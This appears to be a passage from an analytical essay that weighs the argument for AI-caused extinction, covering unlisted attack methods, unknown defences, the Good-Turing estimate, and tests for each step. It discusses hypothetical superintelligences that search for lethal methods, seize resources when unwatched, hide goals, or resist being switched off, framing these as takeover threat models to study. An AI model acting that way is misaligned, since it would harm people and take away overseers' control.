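In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, including from dangers he couldn't describe. His definition of existential catastrophe includes extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's potential. He gave unaligned AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing one, engineered pandemics 1 in 30 and nuclear war 1 in 1,000. He gave "unforeseen" risks from human activity the same chance as engineered pandemics, 1 in 30.

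Ord didn't calculate this figure, and he warns that his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. He didn't choose a tiny number mainly because he thinks the scientists of 1930, if asked to list the existential risks of the following century, would have missed most of the ones in his book. Since he counts unforeseen risks separately from AI, his 1 in 30 isn't an estimate of the chance that a machine finds an unforeseen method. But it shows that a careful person can assign a substantial probability to risks nobody has identified yet.

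Most people assign too little probability to a catch-all category. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a chart of reasons why a car might not start, ending in a branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full chart gave that branch about 8 per cent. Others saw a chart that left out several major causes. They should have given the branch about 47 per cent, but gave it about 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing. A reader who has just studied nuclear war, pandemics and climate change is likely to make the same mistake about other causes of extinction. However, the researchers had made the gaps in their chart themselves, whereas nobody knows how much is missing from a list of lethal methods.

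Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much a list leaves out. I. J. Good, who imagined the ultraintelligent machine, published a method for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 200 birds, including six species that she saw only once. The chance that the next bird will be a species she hasn't seen is roughly 6/200, or 3 per cent. If she had seen nearly every species only once, that would suggest her list was still missing most species.

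Security researchers could apply this method to attacks. If many teams look for ways to cripple a water supply and keep suggesting the same five, the list is probably nearly complete, but it is incomplete if each team suggests something different. The method assumes that the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones. It can therefore estimate what more human teams would find, but a superintelligence might search quite differently, so the result is at best a minimum.

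A more general worry is that appealing to unlisted possibilities would make harmless inventions look dangerous too. Nobody can list every way in which a new particle accelerator or food additive might kill everyone, yet few people fear either. Before CERN started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, its physicists reassured the public with an argument that also covered unlisted dangers. Cosmic rays had been producing more violent collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without destroying the Earth. We have no similar record of superintelligences leaving a planet's inhabitants unharmed. A superintelligence would also have goals, unlike a particle collision, and might search for a lethal method and try again if one failed. Unlisted dangers therefore deserve more weight with AI than with other inventions, but only for someone who already accepts steps 1 and 4.

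### Unknown defences

There may be defences nobody has thought of, just as there may be methods of attack. Kraus comes close to this objection when he writes that "Uncertainty cuts both ways", though he then adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. The reviewer in Reason gives a reason to expect such defences. Markets, societies and ecosystems respond to whatever anyone does to them, often unpredictably, and a machine that tried to steer the world would have to deal with all of them at once. The complexity that is supposed to give the machine options we can't list would also prevent it from listing all the ways its plans could fail.

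People have run into this problem themselves. In 1950 the Australian authorities released the myxoma virus to get rid of rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99 per cent of the animals it infected. Within a few years milder strains had largely replaced it, because a rabbit that took longer to die gave mosquitoes more time to carry the virus to others. The surviving rabbits also had young that were more resistant to the virus. Nobody planned either change, but together they protected the rabbits, which are still common in Australia.

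Unknown defences reduce the danger but don't eliminate it. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.5 that there is an unlisted method that would kill everyone if nothing stopped it, and 0.5 that there is an unlisted defence that would stop it. If the two are independent, the probability that the method exists and nothing stops it is 0.25. Even with the method and the defence equally likely, the risk is far too high for comfort, though it is too low to support the strong conclusion.

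The symmetry between unlisted attacks and unlisted defences isn't complete. The defenders have the advantage of needing only a few thousand survivors, but many defences work only if somebody thinks of them in time. If the hostile machine is much better at searching than anyone on our side, including any AI we can trust, it will find more of the unlisted attacks than we will find of the unlisted defences. Defences like the rabbits' work without anyone finding them, but nobody can plan on having one.

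Some people would also weigh the unknown benefits, since a superintelligence might cure diseases in ways nobody can now describe. It may well do so, but a cure for cancer doesn't make a lethal method less likely to exist. The cure matters when people decide how large a risk they are willing to take, and whether they could get the same cure later with less danger. Soares calls the choice between racing ahead now and never having the benefits a false dichotomy.

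### What would count against each step

Even if nobody can test the whole argument, people can test parts of it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual case for existential risk step by step and looks for holes in it. For example, one reason to expect superhuman systems to pursue goals is that such systems would be worth more money, and anyone can watch whether companies that sell them do better than companies that sell passive tools. Observations like these would count against the steps of the present argument:

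- Gap. Machines stop improving for years at the skills that decide real contests, although developers keep adding computing power and data. Or trained people with ordinary tools go on drawing with the best machines in field after field.
- Foresight. Experts write down in advance every way they can think of to break into a simulated company or win a war game. Much stronger AI systems then play the attacker, and succeed only by methods on the list.
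- Lethality. Detailed studies find that even a billion expert-level systems would need many decades to develop self-copying machines or anything equally deadly. Or someone finds a general argument, like the one about cosmic rays, that covers methods nobody has named.
- Motive. Systems that have a real opportunity to seize resources, and no sign that anyone is watching, repeatedly leave it alone. Researchers also learn to read goals from a system's weights and find no hidden ones.

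The opposite results would support the steps. For instance, if AI attackers kept winning war games by methods missing from the experts' lists, m in the Bayesian calculation should go up.

All of these observations would come from systems weaker than a superintelligence, and the two sides disagree about how much they would show. Yudkowsky and Soares think there will be a gap between the last AI that is too weak to kill everyone and the first that is strong enough, and that people can test their ideas only on the AIs before that gap. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems are strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. If they are right, people will collect relevant evidence for years while mistakes are still survivable. If progress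 is sudden, good results on all four points would be much less reassuring, because they would come from machines quite unlike the first one able to kill everyone.
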